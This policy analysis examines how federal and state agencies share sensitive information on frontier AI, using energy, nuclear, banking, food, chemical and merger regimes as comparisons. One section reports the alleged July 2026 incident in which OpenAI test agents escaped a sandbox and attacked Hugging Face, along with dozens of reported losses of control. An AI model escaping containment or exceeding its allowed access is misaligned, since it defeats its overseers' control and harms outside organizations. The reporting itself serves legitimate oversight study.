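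In June 2024 the agency told the plants that it had found no evidence that the intruders had taken data or got beyond the device. But it warned that they might have reached vulnerability assessments, site security plans and the personal details of workers it had vetted. It classed the breach as a major incident because of the number of people and businesses potentially affected. Encryption probably limited the damage, but the plants waited almost five months for the notice. The portal was also still holding files for the chemical-security programme, whose legal authority Congress had let lapse in July 2023. California's undertaking with CAISI should therefore include a date for returning or destroying the annex, as far as federal records law allows.

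The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took much longer to detect intruders who were reading staff email through a compromised administrator account. The office learned of unusual activity on 11 February 2025, confirmed the next day that it was unauthorized, and told Congress on 8 April that the breach was a major incident. The emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had read about 150,000 messages, from roughly 100 accounts, since mid-2023. The acting comptroller blamed long-standing organizational and structural deficiencies.

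Bloomberg also reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY reduced their electronic sharing with the office after the breach. Banks must answer their supervisor's questions, so they could only change how they sent the information. An AI developer that shares its models with CAISI voluntarily could stop sharing them.

### What governments learned about the July 2026 attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

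An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. In the same article, an unnamed person said OpenAI had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach. Neither named an agency or gave a date. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. These accounts suggest that some contact took place, but they don't show which agency heard first or whether it received anything in writing.

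There is even less information about early notice to the states. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. That could mean OpenAI called him, or that his staff read the news and called OpenAI.

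By early August, 15 other attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)), and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described the group as demanding transparency. A full account from a federal agency might have made their demand unnecessary, but prosecutors often demand original evidence even when they already know the facts. No published account appears to show information passing between federal and state authorities in either direction.

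California learned more once it investigated. Bonta's office served a subpoena in October, and by the time the office sued on 16 November, OpenAI had told it of more than 80 times the company lost control of agents during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta says OpenAI failed to provide detailed information about dozens of them (Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with his office to share information (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

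It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. The statute exempts such reports from public-records requests, so the lack of a published report is almost no evidence that OpenAI didn't file one. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to file. No deaths or injuries have been reported, so the only item that might apply is the one on deception, which excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies because it was running a hacking test with the safeguards off. California could answer that the test was meant to elicit hacking inside the sandbox, not an escape from OpenAI's controls. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This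 suggests that the company saw a gap in the law, though a duty to monitor is different from a duty to report.

If the attack was reportable, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. The company says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. But Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A 15-day deadline counted from that date would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the attack, while one counted from OpenAI's public statement on 21 July would have fallen on 5 August. The May activity may not have met the definition of a reportable incident, since a model can reach the internet without deceiving anyone or raising catastrophic risk.

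New York had an interest because Hugging Face is based there (KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). But neither New York's reporting duty nor Illinois's begins until January 2027. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organizations. Engadget's brief account doesn't mention whether Anthropic notified a government.

The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta may have received a proper report, decided that none was due, or chosen claims that were easier to prove. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report will be anonymized, so it may not show which explanation is correct.

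## How energy regulators share protected information with states

No public account shows federal and state officials exchanging files on the Hugging Face attack. In the electricity industry, federal and state officials have a published procedure for sharing protected information. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can share documents with a state even if they would help someone attack the power grid, and federal law bars the state from releasing them under its public-records law.

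### Why both governments need the same facts

FERC (2026) says it regulates the interstate transmission of electricity, natural gas and oil. It also oversees the reliability of the bulk power system, the high-voltage network that carries electricity over long distances. *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Monitoring of PowerGrid Cyber Security* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2011) reports that this network had about 1,600 participants at the time, and that state utility commissions retain jurisdiction over distribution to end users.

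Substations, which change electricity from one voltage to another, often matter to both regulators. Losing a large one can destabilize the interstate grid, which is FERC's concern, and black out a city, which is the state's. If a utility wants to spend heavily to protect one, the state commission may have to decide how much the utility's retail customers should pay. The commission needs to know why that substation matters to judge the spending.

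Data centres have made the overlap between federal and state authority harder to manage. In June 2026, FERC issued orders to speed up the connection of very large electricity users, although states have historically regulated retail connections. The national association of state commissions had warned that federal regulation of data centres would interfere with states' power to set retail rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

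### What counts as CEII

The U.S. *FAST Act* (2015) added section 215A to the Federal Power Act. Subsection (d) protects "critical electric infrastructure information", which includes the "critical energy infrastructure information" that FERC's rules already covered. Both terms are abbreviated as CEII.

The statutory category covers information about any part of the bulk power system whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. FERC's older category is more specific. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), it covers engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about critical infrastructure that:

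- gives details about producing, moving or distributing energy;
- could help someone plan an attack;
- is exempt from release under FOIA;
- does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

A map showing a substation's location fails the last test, but a study that ranks substations by how many customers would lose power if each one failed should pass all four.

The statute's definition of CEII covers only information that a federal agency generates or receives. Unlike the 2002 infrastructure-information statute, it applies whether or not the agency compelled the company to provide the information. Classified information is excluded and remains under its own rules.

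FERC's CEII Coordinator decides what information qualifies as CEII. The Energy Secretary can also designate CEII, under a separate Energy Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). A designation lasts up to five years unless the agency renews it, and the agency must remove it earlier if disclosure could no longer help anyone damage the grid.

### The bar on public release

Section 215A(d)(1) exempts CEII from FOIA and forbids any federal, state, local or tribal authority to make it available under any law that requires public disclosure. A state commission that receives a records request for CEII can therefore refuse it under federal law, without finding an exemption in state law.

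The second part deals only with public-records laws, so it wouldn't stop a state commissioner from describing a vulnerable substation in a speech. To prevent that, FERC relies on its regulation, which prohibits unauthorized disclosure, and on the agreement it makes state officials sign. The statute also preserves access to CEII for Congress and its auditors, but it doesn't mention state legislatures. A state legislator therefore needs FERC's approval to read a substation study, like anyone else.

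In section 215A, Congress told FERC to "facilitate voluntary sharing" with states, among others, and added that nothing in the section requires anyone to share. A state therefore has no right to a document under the section, but the section doesn't stop it from using state law to demand the document from the utility. A FERC official who follows the agency's sharing rules probably has the authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires, because Congress ordered FERC to write those rules. The section also bars lawsuits over sharing or receiving CEII in accordance with its terms.

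Congress has also used this pair of protections in a provision of the U.S. Code on cybersecurity help for electric utilities. The provision exempts sensitive information from FOIA and bars its release under other disclosure laws.

### A substation study's route to the state

Suppose a utility conducts a study and finds that losing any two of three substations on a hot day would black out a city. It wants to build walls around the substations and buy spare transformers. It asks FERC to approve transmission rates that cover most of the cost, and files the study as evidence. It also asks the state commission to let it charge retail customers for related work on the local network.

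The utility must explain why the study is CEII and how long it should stay protected. It marks the cover and the sensitive pages in bold capitals, adds "DO NOT RELEASE", and, where practicable, files a redacted version for the public. FERC then withholds the full study from the public without deciding whether the utility's claim is correct.

A state engineer can ask for the study in three ways.

| Route | What the state provides | Who decides | Timing |
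|---|---|---|---|
| Join the FERC case | A request to the utility, with a signed protective agreement | The utility must comply unless someone objects; then FERC decides | Five business days from the request |
| File a CEII request | A statement of need and a signed non-disclosure agreement | CEII Coordinator | FERC aims to meet its FOIA deadline, usually 20 working days |
| Ask FERC to share voluntarily | A signed agreement | Director of the FERC office that holds the study, after consulting the Coordinator | Usually at least five business days, so that the utility has notice |

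The first route is usually best while a case is open, because a state commission can become a party by filing a notice on time. But many studies never appear in a case. FERC's physical-security standard for substations, CIP-014, lets utilities keep their compliance evidence on their own premises. FERC decided in 2016 that it can't designate information as protected if its staff review it but never take custody of it.

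A formal request takes more work. The engineer's statement of need must explain what task depends on the study, why she can't do the task without it, whether other information would serve, and how long she needs the study. The Coordinator then weighs her need against the study's sensitivity. The utility gets at least five business days to comment, and FERC must wait at least five more between its decision and the release. If FERC refuses the request, the state can appeal to FERC's General Counsel within 20 business days. The statute then allows a federal court to examine the study privately and decide whether FERC designated it properly, but doesn't provide for the court to review FERC's opinion of how much the state needs the study.

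Voluntary sharing suits emergencies because FERC can share information without first notifying the utility when it needs to address a threat, help law enforcement or spread the information urgently. It can then notify the utility as soon as practicable.

The engineer should ask for a dated, written designation whichever route she uses. The statute's definition depends on a designation, although it also covers information that qualifies under FERC's own rules. If a newspaper later asks the state for the study and the utility's label is the only evidence that the study is protected, the newspaper could argue that the federal bar on disclosure doesn't yet apply.

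The state could instead demand the study directly from the utility. This would avoid FERC's conditions, but federal protection would be less certain. Because the utility has also given the study to FERC, the state could argue that the information is CEII even though the state's copy came from the utility. If no federal agency had ever held the study, the state couldn't make that argument and would have to find an exemption in state law.

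### What the state official signs

In December 2025 FERC posted a stricter agreement for state employees, the *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025), which treats the study as "on loan" to the state. This gives the state a second reason to refuse a records request, though a state law that covers everything an agency holds could also apply to borrowed documents.

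Each colleague who needs the study must sign a separate agreement. The engineer may discuss it only with people FERC has approved to see the same information, and not with anyone outside the United States. That could be awkward for a northern state whose grid connects to Canada's. Congress told FERC to develop separate protocols for sharing with Canadian and Mexican authorities.

The engineer may use the study only for the purpose she gave in her request. If she requested it for the retail-rate case and then noticed signs of poor maintenance, she would need FERC's consent before using it to investigate the utility. She must also declare whether she will put the data into a computer model. If she puts it into one, anyone who sees the model or an analysis derived from the data must sign too.

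The agreement still lets the state act on what it learns. The engineer may use CEII as the basis for advice to people who haven't signed, as long as she doesn't reveal it. She could tell the commissioners that the spare transformers are a reasonable purchase, but not which substations are vulnerable. The commissioners and the office that represents consumers in the case would have to take her word for it or sign the agreement themselves.

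The other main duties have deadlines:

- If the state receives a records request for the study, the engineer tells FERC immediately.
- If someone breaches the state's systems or discloses the study without authority, she tells FERC within two business days and sends a report on the response within five.
- If FERC asks how the state secures the study, she answers within five business days.
- If FERC asks for the study back, she returns or destroys it within fifteen days.
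- If she leaves her job, she returns it first.

FERC may also audit the official's compliance. A state lawyer should read the form closely, because it has at least one mistaken cross-reference. It allows recipients to keep notes "in accordance with Paragraph 7", but paragraph 7 concerns conversations, and notes are covered in paragraph 14. FERC's request page, *Step 1*, still displays an older version for state employees that lacks the two-day deadline and the ban on discussions abroad. The official should ask FERC which version to use.

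Under the agreement, a recipient must protect the study even after the designation ends at five years, until the Coordinator decides or a court finds that the study no longer qualifies.

### Penalties for disclosure

The statute requires sanctions for people at FERC and the Energy Department who knowingly and willfully disclose CEII without authority. FERC's rule provides for dismissal or referral for prosecution, and for referring FERC commissioners to the inspector general. Neither sanctions provision covers state employees.

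FERC tries to fill the gap through the agreement, in which the state official acknowledges that a violation may bring criminal fines of up to $25,000 a day under the Federal Power Act, as well as civil penalties. FERC may also bar her from appearing before it. A state employee could contest the fines, since FERC doesn't normally regulate state agencies. Losing access is probably the more realistic threat, because a state commission that mishandles one study will find it harder to borrow another.

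The rules are clearer for employees of other federal agencies who receive CEII. By law, they face the same penalties as FERC's staff for disclosing it. They can also get it more easily, directly from FERC's staff, by signing an acknowledgement and without giving a detailed statement of need.

Grid operators and utilities think the safeguards on recipients are too weak. In Indicated ISO/RTOs and Indicated Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026), six operators and eight utilities asked FERC to make recipients attest that they follow specified security standards. They argued that an attestation would put FERC in a stronger position against recipients it doesn't otherwise regulate. They also pointed out that the rule leaves out sensitive information that companies exchange among themselves.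 The petitioners have an interest in controlling their own data, and they want requesters to go to them before FERC. But their complaint about verification is fair, because a promise to keep a file secure doesn't protect it if the recipient's computer is insecure.

### The 2014 disclosure

The best-known leak of FERC's grid information came from FERC itself. In 2013 its chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, ordered staff to identify critical substations and simulate the blackouts that would follow if they were destroyed, according to E&E News. In April of that year, gunmen fired on a Pacific Gas and Electric substation in California and disabled 17 transformers.

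National media mentioned the analysis in February 2014 and attributed the information to Wellinghoff, who had left FERC by then. In March, The Wall Street Journal reported that an attack on nine substations could black out the whole country. FERC and the Senate energy committee asked for an investigation, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* (2014).

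The inspector general first concluded, in April, that FERC should have classified the document and protected it accordingly (Power Magazine's *OIG* reported the memorandum that day). The final report, DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), came out the following February and, according to E&E News, found the information sensitive but probably not classified. FERC's staff had described it to investigators as highly sensitive but unclassified. Nobody had settled how to treat the analysis before people began to share it.

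The final report called FERC's controls "severely lacking", as quoted in Troutman Energy Report's *DOE Inspector General Releases Findings on FERC's Handling of Nonpublic Information* (2015). The report's five recommendations included ensuring that staff had the necessary security clearances and adequate training, according to Utility Dive.

Wellinghoff disputed the findings about sensitivity, telling investigators that he had discussed only the "general nature" of the weaknesses with one journalist and that the analysis drew on public sources. He had wanted industry and other agencies to have the information so they could improve security (E&E News' *FERC moving to protect ‘sensitive’ information on the grid*). A senior FERC official replied that the analyses existed nowhere else and would make "a very nice road map" for an attacker. The official's argument is stronger because, although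 anyone may be able to find a substation, the simulations showed which substations to attack together.

In a later report, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that more documents might remain on Wellinghoff's personal devices and criticized FERC's managers for failing to find out. Wellinghoff declined to speak to the investigators. FERC had not made sure that its former chairman kept nothing, even though it requires state engineers to return borrowed studies before they leave their jobs.

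Congress passed section 215A in December 2015. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs Information Security, FOIA Rules* called the section's CEII provisions both a vindication and a rebuke of Wellinghoff's campaign to draw attention to sabotage. The sanctions cover serving commissioners, but neither the statute nor FERC's rule mentions former ones.

### Whether states and the public see enough

There appears to be no public data on how many state officials ask FERC for CEII, how many succeed, or how long they wait. The available evidence is indirect because it doesn't concern state requests in particular. New York's grid operator alone has recently handled between 1,421 and 2,461 CEII requests a year, mostly from companies seeking to connect to the grid, so people do get protected information in large numbers. Grid operators and utilities have also complained that FERC summarily dismissed some operators'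 objections to releasing it, which suggests FERC isn't especially reluctant to share.

Access to protected information may also be of limited use to a commission that has to explain its decisions publicly. If it approves a large expense based on a study that customers can't read, they have to pay without seeing the main evidence. The commission can reduce this problem by publishing the cost, the kind of equipment and its conclusion that the risk is real, while withholding the substations' names and the simulations.

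Critics of FERC's secrecy have focused on utilities that break cybersecurity rules. Michael Mabee, a grid-security campaigner, filed FOIA requests for the names of violators, which FERC and the industry's standards body had withheld for years. He argued that anonymity protected companies from public pressure to improve. In 2019 staff of the two bodies proposed publishing each violator's name, the standards it had broken and the penalty. They abandoned the idea in 2020, when FERC's staff said they would treat each entire filing as CEII and the standards body stopped posting even redacted versions.

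The staff said these details could help an attacker choose a target. That argument is persuasive until the utility fixes the weakness, but much less so afterward. Because of the change, state commissions can't look up which of their own utilities have broken the rules, and may have to request CEII to find out whether customers are paying for a company's mistakes.

FERC's broader defence is that people with good reasons can still get CEII. The 2016 order that set up the current rules described the system as limiting distribution to "those individuals with a need to know". FERC must also separate CEII from the rest of a document where feasible and release what isn't protected. Landowners near a project can get detailed route maps without signing anything. Journalists can sign a separate agreement, which encourages them to consult FERC's lawyers before publishing. Those who sign can't publish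 the protected facts, so they can use them mainly to check a story.

FERC's own rule also makes it easier to withhold a document than to release it. FERC withholds a document once a utility claims protection, before anyone has tested the claim, and keeps withholding it after five years until the Coordinator removes its designation. Wellinghoff's supporters can point to what happened when a vulnerability became public. In March 2014, almost a year after the California shooting but only a month after the first press reports, FERC ordered the industry to write the physical-security standard that became CIP-014. The timing doesn't prove that publicity caused the order, but it makes it hard to argue that publicity only helps attackers.

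### Nuclear safeguards information

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a different method for Safeguards Information, the unclassified details of how nuclear plants and materials are protected. These include guards' response plans, alarm layouts and the location of equipment vital to safety. States need some of this information because their police would help repel an attack and their emergency staff would deal with the consequences. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor-security rules, so officials should check the current text of the regulations described here.

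Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act authorizes the NRC to prohibit unauthorized disclosure. The main handling rules are in 10 C.F.R. §§ 73.21 and 73.22. Before seeing the information, a person must normally have a need to know and pass a background check that includes fingerprinting and an FBI criminal-history search.

Section 73.59 excuses certain state officials from the background check:

- the governor, or a state employee the governor designates;
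- the directors of the state's radiation-control programme and the state's homeland security adviser, or state employees they designate;
- state and local law-enforcement officers;
- state employees who carry out security inspections for the NRC under an agreement with it.

The list doesn't include utility commissioners, so one who wanted to examine the cost of a plant's guard force would need a designation from the governor or a background check. Even the governor must have a need to know.

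A person has a need to know if their official duties require access to the information. Whoever is responsible for protecting the information decides this, and that can be the company that runs the plant. A county sheriff who will lead the response to an attack probably needs the plan for reaching the control room, but not the guards' schedule for the whole year. FERC's Coordinator makes a similar decision about CEII based on a written statement, after hearing from the utility.

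The NRC's security rules are more exact than FERC's. An authorized person must keep a document containing Safeguards Information under control while using it and lock it in a security container afterwards. Each page must be marked "Safeguards Information". Paper copies must be sent in two sealed wrappers, with only the inner one showing what is inside. Staff must work on electronic copies on a computer that isn't connected to an open network and, except in an emergency, send them only by approved secure means. The NRC accepts police forces' own procedures for protecting information, so a sheriff's office doesn't have to run a second system.

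Section 147 also sets clearer penalties than the CEII agreement. Its civil penalties apply to any person who breaks the rules, including a state employee, whether or not the NRC licenses that person, and willful violations can be crimes. But section 147 is less explicit than section 215A about public-records requests. It exempts Safeguards Information from FOIA but has no clause aimed at state records laws. To withhold the information, a state would have to argue that the federal ban on disclosure overrides its own law, or use a state exemption for records that federal law protects.

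The NRC requires a company shipping used reactor fuel to notify the governor, or an official the governor chooses, before the fuel enters the state. The company must give at least seven days' notice by mail or four days' notice by faster means. The state must keep the schedule secret until at least ten days after the shipment enters. But section 147 forbids the NRC to use its powers to hide the routes and quantities of such shipments, so residents can learn that used fuel travels through their town, but not when a shipment will pass.

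## How other regulated sectors share, and how frontier AI differs

Energy and nuclear regulators keep security information from the public mainly because it could help an attacker. Bank supervisors, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal antitrust agencies more often keep a company's information secret to protect the company. When states want this information, bank supervisors can give them examination reports, but the antitrust agencies can't show them a merger filing unless the company agrees.

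### Bank examinations

A bank with a state charter usually has a federal supervisor as well. California's financial regulator and the Federal Reserve, for example, supervised Silicon Valley Bank until it failed in March 2023. State and federal examiners both need a bank's loan files, its internal audits and sometimes its lawyers' advice. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, bank regulators can interview in-house lawyers in full and examine their records, whereas privilege typically limits such interviews in Justice Department investigations.

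A company in another industry would usually lose its privilege by giving the government a lawyer's memo. Congress has protected banks from this at three points:

- When a bank gives information to a federal banking agency or a state bank supervisor as part of its supervision, section 1828(x) of Title 12 preserves the bank's privilege against everyone else.
- When one federal banking agency passes privileged information to another federal agency, section 1821(t) prevents a waiver. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that these protections spare banks a choice between making mandatory disclosures and keeping their privilege.
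- When a federal banking agency gives a state an examination report, section 1828b applies. By PolicyRisk's summary, the transfer waives no privilege, and the recipient must notify the federal agency in writing before passing the report to a third party. The agency can then object or limit the release.

Suppose examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) read a memo in which a New York bank's lawyer admits that the bank's money-laundering checks failed. The FDIC puts the finding in its examination report and sends the report to New York's Department of Financial Services, which orders the bank to fix the checks. If a shareholder suing the bank asks the department for the report, the department must write to the FDIC before releasing it. The bank can still claim privilege over the memo in court.

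Bank supervisors, not the banks, control examination reports. Under Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rules, these reports are the agency's property even when a state holds them. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published many of its confidential documents about the bank. Individual examiners have much less freedom to disclose information. *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*, a section of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for an examiner, "public or private", to reveal borrowers' names or collateral without permission. Those words seem broad enough to cover state examiners.

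New York's Department of Financial Services is a state bank supervisor, and from January it will also receive AI incident reports. Section 1828(x), as JD Supra quotes it, covers the submission "by any person of any information" to such a supervisor. A developer that gave the department a lawyer's memo about an AI incident could therefore argue that it had kept its privilege. No court appears to have considered the point, and one might well find that Congress had only bank supervision in mind. The argument is too uncertain for a company to rely on, and it wouldn't apply to a memo sent to California's emergency office.

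### Food and medicines

The FDA regulates food, drugs and medical devices alongside state health and agriculture departments. Its regulation on sharing information with states (21 CFR 20.88) generally gives communications with state officials "the same status as communications with any member of the public". Unless an exception applies, the FDA can't tell a state inspector anything it would withhold from the public.

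The main exception covers confidential commercial information. The FDA issued its 1995 rule so that it could share such information with states without having to release it to everyone, and to reduce contradictory and duplicate regulation. FDA's *Information Sharing* lists two documents that a state agency must provide first: a statement establishing its authority to protect the information, and a commitment not to disclose it further. The FDA must also have a reason allowed under the regulation, such as the company's permission or a benefit to public health.

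For example, the FDA might trace salmonella to a spice supplier that sells to forty food companies in Texas. The customer list is confidential, but the FDA can send it to the Texas health department under a section 20.88 agreement, and state inspectors can visit the companies the next day. Such an agreement doesn't let the FDA share trade secrets, such as a sauce maker's secret recipe, without the express written authorization of the owner or submitter, according to training slides from the Association of Food and Drug Officials (AFDO, 2020).

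That exclusion is narrow, because the FDA counts something as a trade secret only if it relates directly to how a company makes its product. By the same test, a developer's training method would be a trade secret, but the date of an incident or the number of affected customers would not.

The FDA can also commission state officials who need more information as officers of the agency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure to consultants, advisory committees, State and local government officials* then binds them by the same restrictions as any FDA employee. They may use what they learn only in their work with the FDA, so a state might welcome a commission for a joint inspection but not for its own lawsuit. The FDA's *Confidentiality*, part of an agency manual, recommends sending such officials a letter warning them not to disclose the material, in an envelope marked "To Be Opened By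 Addressee Only."

Section 20.88 also covers information that states send to the FDA. If a state volunteers a company's trade secrets or confidential commercial information as part of a joint effort, the FDA protects them as if the company had submitted them itself. No equivalent protection covers a report that California sends to CAISI.

### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act gives states a stronger right of access than any other regime discussed here. Since 2016, section 2613(d)(4) of Title 15 has provided that confidential chemical information "shall be disclosed" to a state that asks in writing, needs the information to administer or enforce a law, and has an agreement with the EPA. The agreement must ensure that the state has the authority to keep the information confidential and will follow procedures comparable to the EPA's.

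The EPA decides whether a state qualifies for access. Its *Access to Toxic Substances Control Act Confidential Business Information* (2018) asks for two statements, typically from the state's chief legal officer or head of information security. The first covers state law: whether the public-records act exempts business secrets, whether companies can object before a release and appeal to a court, whether officials face penalties for leaks, and whether any state law would force disclosure. The second describes security practices, including locked cabinets, staff training, a list of authorized readers and a way to track copies.

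A state can get this approval before it needs any particular document. If New Jersey had done so and then found an unfamiliar compound in a river, the transfer would go like this:

1. New Jersey sends the EPA a short request that identifies the information, cites the state water law it is enforcing and confirms that its confidentiality rules haven't changed.
2. The EPA approves the request and notifies the manufacturer.
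3. The manufacturer has 15 days to object or go to court. A lawsuit doesn't automatically stop the transfer to the state, although it would stop most other disclosures.
4. The EPA provides the chemical's identity on paper or through secure electronic access.

In an emergency, a state health official or a firefighter can get the information first, and the EPA tells the manufacturer afterwards.

A state official who knowingly and willfully leaks the information can go to prison for up to a year. The U.S. Code applies this penalty to anyone who obtained the information under the section, which avoids the kind of doubt that exists about whether FERC can fine a state employee. It also exempts chemical information from the Trade Secrets Act, so an EPA official who properly transfers it doesn't violate that law.

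Whether states use this right is much less clear. In *Expanded Access to TSCA Confidential Business Information*, the EPA expected only two requests a year from all state, local and tribal governments together, with about 21 hours of work for each. The agency based these figures on its judgment, not on a count of actual requests. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it left the estimated workload unchanged.

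The procedure may discourage requests. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF 2018) objected that the EPA's draft guidance set no deadlines and didn't make clear that disclosure to qualifying states was mandatory. The final guidance gives companies a fixed 15-day notice period but still sets no deadline for the EPA's decision. In *State Access to Confidential Business Information Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2025), ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies, asked the EPA to answer requests within 30 days. Seven years after the guidance came out, states were still asking for a simpler process, so an AI law that gave them a right to federal test results would also need a deadline for answering their requests.

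### Merger filings

Companies planning a large merger must file documents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing it. Section 18a(h) of Title 15 exempts the filings from FOIA and bars anyone from making them public, except as relevant to a legal proceeding. It still allows disclosure to Congress but doesn't mention states.

State attorneys general can also sue to block a merger, so they asked the FTC for the merger filings. In *Mattox v. FTC* and *Lieberman v. FTC*, both decided in 1985, the attorneys general of Texas and Connecticut argued that a confidential transfer to another law-enforcement office wouldn't make the documents public. Both federal appeals courts rejected the argument. These cases suggest a legal risk for CAISI if it sends a state a company's file from a cooperative research agreement. The law on those agreements forbids the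 laboratory to let a partner's secrets be "disclosed", which is a broader term than "public".

The ban depends on how the government obtained the document. DOJ says the agencies must by law keep merger filings confidential. The U.S. Code also restricts documents that the FTC compels in an investigation, and outsiders normally need the consent of whoever produced them to examine them. But Congress made an exception to this consent rule for state law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep the documents confidential and use them only for official purposes. The FTC might therefore be able to share a company's internal email if it obtained the email through a subpoena, but not if the company attached the same email to its merger filing.

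Merging companies often solve the problem by signing a waiver. If two supermarket chains want to merge, they can allow the FTC to share their filing with, say, Arizona's attorney general, who signs a confidentiality agreement in return. The FTC and Arizona can then work out together which towns would lose a competing store. The chains benefit because they need the merger to go through, and a coordinated review is usually quicker than two separate ones. An AI developer has less to gain from a waiver. It doesn't need a state's approval to release a model, so it may see a state's interest in its CAISI results only as a risk.

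Some states have stopped relying on waivers. Laws that Washington and Colorado passed in 2025 require companies to send the state attorney general a copy of their federal merger filing if they have their principal place of business in the state or large enough sales there. The state must keep the copy confidential but can share it with other states that have similar laws and protections. These states responded to the federal ban by requiring companies to file a second time. AI developers that oppose sharing by CAISI should expect the same response. New York's act already requires developers that follow a federal standard to send the state its own copy of incident reports.

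### The regimes side by side

| | Legal authority | Company's consent | Use restriction | Public-records protection | Privilege | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 12 U.S.C. §§ 1828(x), 1828b; agency rules | Not required | Supplying agency can object before the state passes a report on | Federal law requires confidential treatment | Preserved | Crime to reveal borrowers' names or collateral without permission |
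| Food and medicines | 21 C.F.R. § 20.88 | Required for trade secrets | Joint enforcement or regulation | State must show that its own law protects the information | No special rule | None in the sharing rule for state staff |
| Chemicals | 15 U.S.C. § 2613(d)(4) | Not required; 15 days' notice | Administering or enforcing a law | State must show that its own law protects the information | No special rule | Up to a year in prison, including for state staff |
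| Mergers | 15 U.S.C. § 18a(h) | Required | Set by the waiver | FOIA exemption; state's copy depends on state law | No special rule | Trade Secrets Act for federal staff |
| Energy (CEII) | Section 215A(d), Federal Power Act | Not required; FERC normally gives notice | Purpose in the state's request | Federal law bars release by the state | No special rule | Sanctions for federal staff; uncertain fines for state staff |
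| Frontier AI | State acts for reports to states; no general federal power to send files to states | Not required by the state acts; usually needed for CAISI's files | Set by agreement | State exemptions for state copies; FOIA for federal copies | Usually lost if a company volunteers a lawyer's memo | Trade Secrets Act for federal staff |

Frontier AI has the least developed rules of any sector in the table, but a legislator couldn't fix this by copying another sector's rules. AI differs from the other sectors in several ways, two of which are good reasons to share less.

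### What to share less of

Banks must admit examiners, and companies must file before they can lawfully complete a large merger, so their regulators can share what they collect and still receive more. CAISI depends on developers to volunteer information, and they could stop if it were shared. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied security rules in seven regulated settings, including the nuclear and chemical industries, and concluded that a binding federal security regime for AI developers would need new legislation. Until Congress passes such legislation, CAISI has a good reason to get developers' consent before sharing the technical files they volunteer.

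That argument is much weaker for the incident reports that the states require. However, a developer that distrusts the recipients could write only two sentences and leave the state to ask for the rest.

Technical details can also help people misuse a model. If the FDA leaked a soft drink's recipe, it would mainly harm the company that owned it, but if CAISI leaked a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, it could harm the public. The developer's consent is not enough to make this kind of transfer safe, because the developer can accept a risk to its own business but not one to the public.

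Officials should share such details with fewer people than they would merger information, even when the developer agrees to wider sharing. Energy and nuclear regulators are better models for this than the FDA or the antitrust agencies. A state health department planning for a biological attack needs to know that a model makes one easier, but it probably doesn't need the prompts. A state laboratory trying to reproduce the result does need the prompts, but it should have to explain why the work can't be done at CAISI.

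### Differences that call for other safeguards

#### No settled federal regulator

The FDA's rule protecting information that states send it applies to officials who perform "counterpart functions" to its own. No federal body does the same job in AI as California's emergency office or New York's financial regulator, so the states have no single obvious recipient for their reports.

This argues for a more precise agreement, not for less sharing. A bank supervisor can send a report to the FDIC and know roughly what the FDIC will do with it, but an official sending an AI report has to specify what the recipient will do with it. The need to share may well be greater for frontier AI, since no single regulator can be expected to have all the relevant information.

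#### The dispute over who may regulate

Federal and state bank supervisors disagree on many issues, but neither expects the other to use an examination report to eliminate its role. AI officials can't assume the same while the Justice Department has a task force to challenge state AI laws.

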